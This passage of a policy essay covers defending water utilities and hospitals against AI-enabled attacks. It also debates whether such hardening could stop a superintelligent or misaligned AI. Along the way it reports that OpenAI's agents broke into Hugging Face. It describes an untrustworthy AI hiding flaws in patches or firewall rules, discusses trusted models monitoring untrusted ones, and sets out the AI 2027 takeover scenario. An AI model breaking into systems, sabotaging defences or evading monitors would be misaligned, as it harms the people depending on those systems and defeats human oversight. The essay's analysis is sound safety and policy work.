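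| Separating networks | Moving from office computers to the controls | Months to years | Physical separation holds much better than software settings |
| One-way links | Sending commands back along a data connection | Weeks to months | The direction holds, because the hardware enforces it |
| Strong authentication | Logging in with a stolen or guessed password | Days to months | Weaker, since a flaw may bypass the login |
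| Filtering in front of the device | Delivering a known exploit or an abnormal command | Days to months | Much weaker if it only recognises known attacks |
| Manual operation | Turning a break-in into a loss of service | Months of training | Holds, if there are enough staff |
| Spare parts | Making physical damage last | Weeks to years, depending on delivery | Holds, unless many sites need the same part |
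| Tested offline backups | Destroying or corrupting the settings | Weeks | Weaker if the attacker altered the settings before the backup |
| Rehearsed recovery | Prolonging the outage | Weeks, then regular practice | Holds, but simultaneous attacks strain it |

### Cutting the routes to the device

The obvious first step is to take the device off the internet. Public search tools index connected equipment, and the NCSC warns that attackers are very likely to find anything listed there. Owners can use the same tools to look for forgotten devices that are still online.

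Suppliers still need access to do maintenance. The NCSC recommends turning their connection on only when they need it and routing it through a guarded intermediary. The pump controller connects outward to the intermediary and never accepts a connection from outside. The owner must keep the intermediary patched, but that is much easier than patching the pump because the water keeps flowing while the intermediary restarts. The NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)* therefore advises operators to spend money on modern boundary equipment that they can update and replace easily. But attackers already favour firewalls and remote-access gateways, so an owner who neglects the new device may be no better off.

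Separating networks limits what an attacker can do after breaking into the office computers. The strictest version is physical separation, where the pumps and the billing department share no switches, servers or cables. Many organisations instead use virtual networks, which use software settings to divide traffic on shared equipment. Australian Signals Directorate (2026), in guidance published with CISA and other agencies in July, calls such settings "minimally effective" and accepts them only as a step towards something stronger. An attacker who takes over the shared equipment can change the settings.

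Full separation takes a long time because the two sides often depend on each other in ways that nobody has written down. If the control room's computers check passwords with a server in the office, pulling out the cable could lock the engineers out of those computers. Clocks, backups and network addresses can also depend on the office. The agencies recommend keeping the isolation plan on paper and rehearsing it on all vital systems together, since a test of one system may miss what it needs from the others.

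Operators don't have to cut everything at once. The July guidance gives an example of an imaginary electricity company that isolates itself in five steps as a threat grows:

1. It stops remote workers from reaching the control systems.
2. It stops staff in its own offices from doing so.
3. It cuts all other links between the office and control networks.
4. It cuts the less important links to other control systems.
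5. It isolates the vital systems completely.

The company decides in advance what will trigger each step. A water company with stations spread over a large area may never reach the fifth step, because its stations communicate over a telephone company's lines. The agencies tell such operators to treat those lines as hostile and encrypt everything sent over them, using separate devices rather than the controllers' built-in encryption.

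Isolation also makes patching harder. An isolated system falls behind on updates, and staff start moving files to it on USB drives, which can carry malware. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, could spread this way. The computer that checks the drives may also stop receiving updates.

A one-way link, or data diode, reduces the need to carry files. It has a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so readings can leave the plant but nothing can come back through the link, however skilled the attacker. Office staff can then consult a copy of the readings without accessing the plant's computers. Some systems stop working over a diode because they wait for an acknowledgement that cannot arrive. The NCSC warns against fixing this by fitting a second diode in the opposite direction, since the pair recreates a two-way connection. A diode that sends data into the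 plant does not block malicious files.

For connections that must run both ways, the NCSC wants people to log in with a second factor that a fake website can't capture. Old controllers usually can't support this, so the owner sets it up on the gateway in front of them. The second factor stops someone who has bought or guessed a password, but not someone who exploits a flaw in the gateway.

Of the measures that protect an unpatched device, better AI most weakens filters that look for known attacks, because they miss new exploits and models can now write those easily. A filter that admits only expected messages does better. Suppose a pump normally runs at between 20% and 80% of full speed. A gateway that rejects any setting outside that range would block a command to run at 150%, even if the attack were new. But it would allow a command to run at 20% all night, which might be enough to empty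 a reservoir.

### Working without the computers

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) asks operators to be able to run their vital systems in isolation for three months while delivering essential services. During that time, staff would have to manually handle much of the data that these systems normally exchange with others automatically.

The Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021 shows why operators need to be able to run a system after disconnecting it from other networks. Criminals got into the company's office network through an old remote-access account that required only a password. The company then shut down its 8,850 km fuel pipeline as a precaution, and parts of the US East Coast were short of fuel for a week. A second login factor might have kept the criminals out, and preparing to run the pipeline without the office systems might have let the company keep fuel moving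 after they got in.

Isolation may come too late, because an intruder can leave behind a program that acts weeks later. The Australian agency therefore also wants operators to be able to rebuild their vital systems from scratch. They need tested offline copies of each device's settings and software, and spare equipment near the places where it might fail. Settings for a controller installed twenty years ago may exist only on that controller, so for some utilities the first backup would be a large improvement.

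These measures barely depend on how the attacker got in, so they are the most durable defence against stronger AI. Their weakness is that many operators would want the same technicians, fuel and chemicals in a crisis. The July guidance tells operators to check what priority their suppliers have promised them. If AI lets attackers hit many small utilities at once, a recovery plan that relies on one regional contractor might fail because twenty towns need that contractor on the same morning.

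### Months for the attackers, years for the utilities

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) told business leaders that they expected the most advanced AI models to transform attack and defence. Their statement, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months" and asked organisations to cut unnecessary connections, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access and prepare for break-ins. The agency heads admitted that none of this was new, and they offered no money.

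Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, was one of the signatories. Seven weeks earlier, CISA had launched its own version of CI Fortify, which told operators to assume that in a conflict attackers would already have some access to their control networks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agency said isolation and recovery planning could reduce this threat "within the next few years". Both timescales are probably realistic, which weakens the case for a short delay. Six months would be enough for a utility to make its first backups, but probably not to separate its networks.

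CISA has begun assessing how well individual operators could run in isolation, starting with a pilot. Its regional offices, which will do much of this work, have lost many staff, though the government has approved 329 new hires across the agency. Andersen noted that an electricity company can supply one customer before another, but water systems aren't built to do that. In *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the guidance is not binding but expects it to matter in insurance disputes and lawsuits after an attack.

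In May, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers old flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. Equipment that can't take the updates will need replacing or protecting in some other way, as National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for 'vulnerability patch wave'* reports.

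ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research, announced a programme for hospitals called UPGRADE in May 2024. It aims to cut the time between detecting a flaw in a device and safely installing a patch to a matter of days. ARPA-H named ten teams in November 2025 and committed up to $43 million, according to its *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*. Vanderbilt University's share is up to $7 million, according to its *Vanderbilt researchers receive funding for ARPA-H UPGRADE project to protect medical devices* (2026). A team at Northeastern University is building software replicas of a whole hospital's devices, so that staff can see what a patch would disrupt before they install it. Another team, led by the company Galois, is looking for ways to protect a flawed device by changing its settings or the network around it.

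UPGRADE addresses the right problem, but it took eighteen months after its announcement to choose its teams, and none of them appears to have published results from a working hospital yet. The agency's funding has also been unsteady. BioSpace's *Former DARPA Official Jackson Named ARPA-H Head* reports that in August 2025 the government cancelled about $150 million of ARPA-H research, including projects to prevent cyberattacks on hospitals. It is unclear whether the cuts affected UPGRADE.

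### Restricting models or helping operators

Aspen Digital (2026), a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, argues that the US government has focused on restricting AI models when it should have been helping the people who run critical infrastructure. It expects attackers to use open models instead, while defenders who obey the rules go without the restricted ones. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, commercial models refused to analyse the evidence and its staff had to use the open model GLM-5.2. Aspen Digital wants CISA to offer operators a catalogue of AI tools, with worked examples and training, because a model's findings are of little use to someone who can't check them.

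In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argue that restrictions on AI models are temporary at best and that many of the most urgent fixes have nothing to do with AI. They think the hard part is getting patches to work on fragile, understaffed systems that must run continuously. They want the government to measure how exposed the country is and shorten recovery times, and don't expect AI companies to do this for it.

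Ee and Kraprayoon had already given a partial answer in June, when they defended restricted access as a way to gain time to help operators. They proposed that national laboratories build replicas of industrial control systems, so that engineers could test AI tools there before using them at a real waterworks.

Aspen Digital's complaint about the balance of effort is fair, though it leaves out CI Fortify. The two policies hardly compete for resources, since an export order takes up lawyers' time rather than that of the engineers a waterworks needs. Aspen Digital's remedy also suits some operators better than others. A model can help a utility map its network and draft an isolation plan, but someone still has to visit the pumping station, move the cables and practise running the pumps by hand.

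### When a hurried change causes the outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a faulty update, which was meant to help its software recognise new methods of attack. The update made the computers crash, and many crashed again every time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

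CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that could not start were unable to download the fix. Technicians had to go to many of the machines, start them in a special mode and delete the bad file. Some customers had chosen to run an older version of the software so that others would encounter any problems first. This did not protect them, because the setting applied only to new versions of the program, not to this kind of update. CrowdStrike later promised to release such updates in stages.

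The result was much like a successful attack, though no attacker was involved, and a rush to harden pumps and ventilators could do the same on a smaller scale. A utility with 40 pumping stations can reduce the danger by changing one station first and watching it for a few days. If the change is faulty, the utility has to send a crew to only one station, rather than the 40 crews it might need if it had changed every station overnight.

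Waiting leaves the other 39 stations exposed for those few days, which is worth the risk only if attackers can't reach them from the internet. A utility that has already disconnected its controllers therefore has time to test its patches properly. The spare parts and manual procedures it prepared for an attack will also help if one of its own updates goes wrong.

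## Could hardening hold against much more capable AI?

A water utility that has disconnected its controllers and practised running its pumps by hand is fairly well protected against the models attackers have today. It might not be safe from a model that hacks far better than any person, or from a superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task.

Much of this debate concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI system called Consensus-1 takes control of the world and kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Pessimists have at least five reasons to think hardening would fail against such a system, and some also apply to weaker systems.

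### Capability grows faster than institutions change

AISI, the British institute that tests AI models, measures the length of a hacking task by how long a human expert would need to finish it. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of tasks models could finish 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since far exceeded both trends.

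Suppose a water utility begins a two-year programme to replace its pump controllers. If the length of tasks AI models can finish kept doubling every 4.7 months, attackers' models would be finishing tasks about 34 times as long by the time the utility was done. AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes, which would grow to about nine hours. At the slower November rate, the growth would be eightfold.

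That does not mean 34 times as much harm. The attackers at Aliquippa probably needed only a weak password on a controller that was open to the internet, and a model that could work for nine hours would not have let them do any more there. It also would not help against a pump that isn't connected to anything, unless the attacker found another way in. The extra ability matters most for targets between these extremes, such as a network where an intruder has to take dozens of steps without getting stuck. The damage there still depends on how many people attack, what the network controls and how soon its owner can restore it.

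AISI's tasks are also a narrow sample. They are self-contained exercises, only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks can't measure the limit of its ability. AISI says its curve is "not a future prediction". On the other hand, AISI limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare them over time, and they do better with more tokens.

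Helen Toner wants to use the adaptation buffer to prepare, but she would not "particularly like our chances" if several new kinds of misuse arrived within a few years, along with economic upheaval and the possibility of losing control of superintelligent systems. She also worries that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies the dangers of superhuman AI. Its *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) predicts worse information security and less "waking up" to the danger than the AI 2027 scenario does.

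In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover the world's forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit sensors, lamps and air filters in our buildings.

This criticism of the scenario is fair, but it is less reassuring about the next two years. A utility that can install new controllers only during a planned shutdown has to wait for one, even if a model writes the settings in a minute. Disconnecting equipment and stocking spare parts would help in the meantime.

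### One success may be enough

Much of the world has been safe only because nobody bothered to attack it. *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI* cites unpatched email servers, internet-connected alarm clocks and pacemakers. Their weak security has mattered little because hacking was expensive and attackers had richer or easier targets. If AI makes attacks cheap, defenders will have to protect all of these things, because an attacker needs to find only one that they missed.

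Researchers have argued for decades about whether cyberattackers have an advantage over defenders. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that in land warfare an invader is traditionally thought to need three times as many soldiers as the defender, while many people believe that cyberattacks favour the attacker. But hacking played a smaller part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine than that belief would suggest. Lohn collected nine arguments for each side. One argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need to succeed only once, and one argument that defenders do is that attackers must get through every defence. Both can be true, because attackers can choose among many targets but must still defeat every layer of defence at the target they choose.

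Suppose an attacker tries a hundred waterworks one after another, with a 1% chance of breaking into each. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If each failed attempt also has a 50% chance of exposing the attacker and ending the campaign, that chance falls to about 2%.

In *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research similarly writes that a spy inside an AI company who would have succeeded on the hundredth attempt still fails if the company catches and fires them after the first. Catching an attempt helps less against criminals whose own government protects them, because they can keep trying.

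The harm from one successful attack also varies. A town that loses its water for a week suffers badly, but the rest of the country can help. A break-in to nuclear command might be catastrophic. If all hundred waterworks use the same controller, a single new flaw could let an attacker stop them all on the same day. The pessimists' argument is most convincing for shared flaws and for the few targets where one failure would be unacceptable.

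Buterin expects defenders to win in the end. He accepts that a superintelligent bug finder would reveal many flaws if only attackers had it, but argues that if everyone had such tools, developers would run them before release and find the flaws first. He expects some flaws to survive in software that isn't critical to security and where people struggle to specify what a program should do, but not in "the thing keeping us alive". His evidence includes a chart of falling bug rates based on a survey by an AI research tool, which is weak support for such a large claim.

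The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* agrees that hardening could hold in principle, because a system that an ideal defender designed and ran would have no vulnerabilities for even an ideal attacker to exploit. In practice, it expects many dramatic incidents unless security practices change substantially. Even if Buterin is right about new software, old pump controllers would stay vulnerable.

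### People can be persuaded

Perfect software does not help if an employee gives an attacker access. More than a decade ago, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky tested whether an AI could persuade people to let it out of confinement. He played the AI while other people played its guards, and he often, but not always, talked them into letting him out.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested real models much more carefully. Its four experiments included 6,923 people to persuade and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The median discussion lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

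The researchers offered the human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000, and let 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, choose the topics and do paid research beforehand. The AI models were still more persuasive than every human group, shifting opinions by about 13 points on average.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
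| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were very bad at noticing when their partner made things up.

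Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants in the first three experiments again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Changing a stranger's opinion of a policy is much easier than persuading an engineer to open a control network. The participants had little at stake, while an engineer has colleagues to consult and a job to lose. But an attacker could try thousands of employees, and it would not matter that the effect fades, because the engineer would only have to believe the story long enough to open the connection.

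Training staff to spot manipulation looks unpromising, since the participants were so bad at noticing false claims. Slowing the conversation down may work better. A utility could refuse any request for access until an employee had phoned the supposed sender on a known number and a colleague had agreed. If an AI could fool each employee 5% of the time, independently, it would fool both only 0.25% of the time. The figure would be higher if a story that fooled one employee was more likely to fool the other. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, by the RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater, also favours requiring several people to authorise an action. It argues that an AI can't be sure of persuading people and risks detection when it tries.

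Buterin would give people their own AI systems to check what they read. A persuader would then face a person helped by a slightly weaker AI, instead of the person alone. Taiwan's Message Checker app, which scans messages on a user's phone, is an early example. Buterin admits that getting everyone to use such tools within a few years would be very hard, so he would concentrate on politicians, civil servants and programmers.

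### Attacks that nobody has imagined

Defenders can block only the attack routes they know about. The processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown were in chips for years before researchers revealed them, so an organisation could have installed every patch and still been exposed. A system much more intelligent than people might find many more such routes, and some might not involve computers.

This is central to the case that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default. One chapter is called "We'd Lose", and the book's *Resources for Chapter 6* calls trying to counter or contain superintelligent AI "a dicey affair". Holden Karnofsky similarly argues in Cold Takes' *AI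 Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that an AI attack could succeed against the combined forces of the world. The Argument's critical review of the book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, disputes other parts of the case but grants that a superintelligence could probably kill us.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that even a superintelligence has to obey mathematics and physics. They imagine an AI called AIvan trying to read a message between two people, Alice and Bob. As AIvan gets stronger, Alice and Bob take their keys offline, block radio signals with metal shielding and switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once.

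Suppose Alice wants to send the code 4821, and the key is 7593. She adds each pair of digits and keeps only the last digit of each sum, which gives 1314. If AIvan intercepts 1314, it learns nothing about the code, because for every possible four-digit code there is exactly one key that would have produced 1314, and all the keys are equally likely. More intelligence does not help, since the intercepted message contains no information about the code.

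But AIvan could read the code over Alice's shoulder, steal the key or trick Bob. The proof covers the message in transit, not the people and machines at either end. Isolation has the same weakness, as Stuxnet showed. Vermeer and Heitzenrater present their idea as a hypothesis and don't claim that perfect defence is possible. They aim to make attacks slower, more expensive and easier to detect, which is sensible as long as defenders can survive the attacks that succeed.

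Buterin applies similar reasoning to the biological attack in *AI 2027*. He suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, quick warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity, so an 18-fold reduction would bring that to one or fewer. These factors are rough guesses, though, and Buterin says his argument doesn't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules.

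He also lists three conditions for these defences to work. The AI must not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, must not be able to hack every country's defences at once, and must not dominate public information so completely that nobody tries to resist. Most of his other defences therefore depend on secure computers, even those against a biological virus.

### Defences built by an untrustworthy AI

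If people can't harden the world fast enough without AI, they have to trust the AI that does the work. A system with aims of its own could write a patch with a hidden flaw or leave a serious vulnerability out of its report. A utility that asked it to write 500 firewall rules might not notice one that let in commands from an unauthorized address.

Shlegeris accepts this danger but thinks trustworthy AI could make security much easier. In his June 2024 post, he describes four ways an AI company could use it against disloyal employees:

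- An AI could check every command an employee types. It would block the most suspicious ones, alert a colleague and flag doubtful ones for review.
- Employees could ask an AI to do sensitive jobs for them. They would then no longer need the access that would let them cause harm.
- An AI could write very detailed permissions, so that each program could reach only what it needed. Good tools for this already exist, but people seldom use them because they are so tedious to set up.
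- An AI could investigate every automatic warning, including those that busy staff would ignore.

These measures could also help a hospital or a utility, which has even less time to read every warning, but a small organisation may lack the staff to set them up. Shlegeris is "very unsure" whether they would radically reduce security risks overall, though he thinks they could make it much harder for insiders to steal large amounts of data.

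His argument assumes that the AI doing the checking is not trying to undermine the checks. He suggests that companies could use the same methods to have trusted models watch untrusted ones. The trusted model would probably be weaker, so it might not recognise sabotage by a stronger one. But it might not have to understand everything. A small program can check a mathematical proof about code no matter who wrote it, and several models from different developers are less likely to hide the same flaw, unless they are working together.

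The most basic kinds of hardening are also the easiest to check. An engineer can see whether a cable is unplugged, and a crew can test whether it can run the pumps by hand. An untrustworthy AI is a much greater danger in work that people can't inspect, such as rewriting millions of lines of old code.

### Misuse by people and action by AI systems

Toner's argument for adaptation covers only misuse, in which people use AI to do harm. She is much less hopeful about adapting to a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. She writes that people have long experience with dangerous tools being obtained by those who would misuse them, but none with machines more capable than themselves.

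Hardening is a fairly good defense against misuse. Criminals usually want money, so they may give up on a target that becomes too expensive to attack. Defenders may also have newer models than criminals do, though Toner thinks this works only to some extent and in some cases. Hardening also works where restrictions don't. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) estimates that having AI models report malicious prompts could gain a few months at best, because open models that people run themselves won't report them.

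A misaligned system might be the most capable one in the world, so defenders could have nothing better to use against it. If they used it every day, it might already have access to the networks they want to protect. It might also wait to attack until it was likely to win. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a scenario in which an AI gradually gathers power and resources before trying to take over. The paper acknowledges that such scenarios rely on analogy and thought experiments because there are no historical examples.

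Hardening could still help in that scenario. If the AI needs money, computers or copies of itself on other machines, secure systems make these harder to get, and each failed attempt might reveal its intentions. A company that controls the computers the AI runs on can shut it down, whereas it usually can't have a hacker abroad arrested. The concern isn't purely theoretical, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

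So the same measure can work against criminals but fail against a misaligned AI. Stopping 99% of criminal attacks on waterworks would do a great deal of good. But if a misaligned system needs only one success to take permanent control, stopping 99% of its attempts may just delay it.

### What the optimists and pessimists really disagree about

Few people in this debate would deny that better defences help against ordinary criminals. They disagree mainly about how far ahead the most capable system will be. Buterin thinks defence is unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, and he hopes to prevent that. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect people to keep up with a superintelligence.

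Whether hardening holds depends as much on the speed of progress as on the delay between developers. AISI estimated in July that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking. If the length of the tasks that models can finish doubles every 4.7 months, closed models can finish tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open models can. If AI research sped up until that length doubled every month, the same delay would make the closed models' tasks 16 to 128 times as long. Defenders with the second-best model might cope with the smaller gap but would probably be helpless against the larger one.

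The two sides also disagree about what hardening has to achieve. Buterin thinks it could work without guaranteeing victory, because an AI that already held a powerful position would be reluctant to risk an attack that would probably fail at least in part. That is plausible for an AI with something to lose, but one that expected its developers to replace it next month might attack even with poor odds.

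Finally, they disagree about whether people could trust the defensive AI systems. In *AI 2027*, one AI ends up in control of the world, so it could also control production of the defences Buterin relies on. His plan requires several strong systems that don't cooperate against people, and nobody knows whether the world will have them.

Buterin nevertheless agrees with the pessimists that slower progress would be safer. He thinks superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. But his argument suggests that holding back a finished model could be dangerous. If one company kept improving its best system for years without releasing it, nobody else might have anything strong enough to defend against it.

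## Can companies afford to hold a model back?

A company that holds back a finished model gives up sales, and its rivals may win its customers in the meantime. How much this costs depends largely on whether the rivals wait too.

### Two companies with the same choice

Suppose two companies have each finished a model that is very good at hacking. Each can release its model now or wait six months. The table shows what they would earn in billions of dollars, with company A's earnings first. The numbers are invented.

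| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| **A releases** | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B waits, A earns 10 by releasing and 8 by waiting, because a release wins some of B's customers. If B releases, A earns 5 by releasing and only 3 by waiting. Whatever B does, A earns more by releasing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and earn 5, although both would have earned 8 by waiting. They earn less because they spend heavily to beat each other and because the attacks that follow put customers off. The table leaves out the harm to hospitals and waterworks because the companies don't pay for it.

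Companies deciding whether to hold a model back face a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the leading AI companies.

### What would make waiting pay

Each company earns 2 more by releasing than by waiting, whatever its rival does. Any change that raised the payoff from waiting, relative to releasing, by more than 2 for each company would make both wait.

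A shared rule could do this. If a regulator fines a company 3 for releasing early, releasing earns 7 or 2, while waiting still earns 8 or 3. If the regulator catches only half of the companies that break the rule, the fine has to be more than 4 for waiting to earn more on average.

Liability works like a fine that a company pays only if something goes wrong. A 10% chance of paying 30 in damages has an expected cost of 3, which would be enough. But the victims would have to trace the attack to the model and show that the company was at fault. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under that standard, a company with good filters might owe nothing after an attack on a hospital that had left its network exposed. The company would have a reason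 to build the filters, but little reason to hold the model back until the hospital had secured its network.

Customers might reward caution. If their approval is worth 3 to any company that waits, waiting earns more than releasing whether the rival waits (11 against 10) or releases (6 against 5). But customers may reward a company only if it waits while its rival releases. Waiting would then still earn more if the rival released, but less if the rival also waited (8 against 10). One company would wait, the other would release, and attackers would use the released model.

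A company can also sell restricted access while the public waits. According to the Indian business newspaper Mint, Anthropic planned to charge Project Glasswing's members five times as much for Claude Mythos Preview as for its predecessor, Opus. At that price, Anthropic would need only a fifth as much usage to earn the same revenue. Selling restricted access makes waiting cheaper without any new law, but it also gives the company a reason to favor defenders who can pay over those who most need help.

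Some companies may care about more than earnings. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic as saying that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Suppose company A fears the harm so much that it values both companies waiting at 11 instead of 8. It would wait if it were sure that B would, and release otherwise. If B had the same preferences, proof that the other had stopped would be enough for each company to wait, without a fine.

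### What Anthropic earned while it waited

Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October before it sold shares to the public, gives an idea of the real sums. The annual revenue below is from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and the half-year and second-quarter figures are from The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*. The last figure is from Bloomberg, as cited in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

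| Period | Revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual figure from the prospectus |
| April to June 2025 | $787 million | From the prospectus; quarterly figures are normally unaudited |
| January to March 2026 | About $4.7 billion | Half-year revenue minus the second quarter; normally unaudited |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | From the prospectus; normally unaudited |
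| July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion | Press report, not in the prospectus |

Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the public for 63 of the 91 days from April through June. Its revenue that quarter was still nearly 15 times that of a year earlier and about two and a half times that of the previous quarter. Holding back its best model did not ruin the company. But nobody knows how much it would have earned by selling Mythos Preview to everyone, so the wait may still have cost it revenue.

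Growth slowed to 45% in the next quarter, after Anthropic released Fable 5. The blogger thezvi partly blames the weak reception of Anthropic's Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, having a worse product than a rival hurt growth more than the 63-day wait did.

Anthropic takes in about $7.7 billion every six weeks at its third-quarter rate. Delaying a new model would leave most of that revenue untouched, because the existing models stay on sale. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, a six-week delay would cost roughly $770 million. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could afford many such delays.

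Some of Anthropic's bills continue during a delay. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the company expected to owe about $3.1 billion a month for computing power from SpaceXAI alone by December, or $4.3 billion over six weeks. It can use those computers to serve customers while a training run is on hold, so little of that money has to be wasted. A lost customer would be harder to replace, and five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year.

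Shareholders would find it hard to force Anthropic to release a model. The company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it is legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. The founders also hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

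Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund explain the company's reasoning, which closely follows the table above. If Anthropic slowed down alone, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It now promises to keep its existing protections whatever others do. It recommends stronger protections for the whole industry, and will adopt them itself if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

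The old pledge was never quite a promise to pause regardless of competitors, though many people had read it that way. A footnote in the later versions let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily think the promise was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

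The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because the admission would trigger expensive work or a pause. A hardening condition could create a similar temptation. If a company could release its model as soon as it judged the country's waterworks secure, it would have a reason to reach that conclusion.

Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Nine months later it delayed its next model, but only for a few weeks, and no rival agreed to do the same.

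### What companies held back in 2026

On 30 November Anthropic described three separate delays, which some reports treated as one. It had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models and limited its own staff's use of one frontier model. Mathur makes clear in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the six-week delay applies only to pretraining, although Johnson applied it to the release. Amodei said the company would extend the training delay if its progress by January was not good enough.

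| What waited | When the wait began | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general release of a Mythos-class model | April | Safeguards against misuse |
| OpenAI's training of its most advanced models | September | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Better control of unauthorised actions |
| Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | November | Better alignment and better security for its weights |
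| Anthropic's general release of new frontier models | By November | Better classifiers for detecting misuse |
| Anthropic's full internal use of one frontier model | By November | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |

These are all safeguard conditions, not hardening conditions. For example, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built monitoring that alerts its safety staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and automatically pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time (Fortune, 2026).

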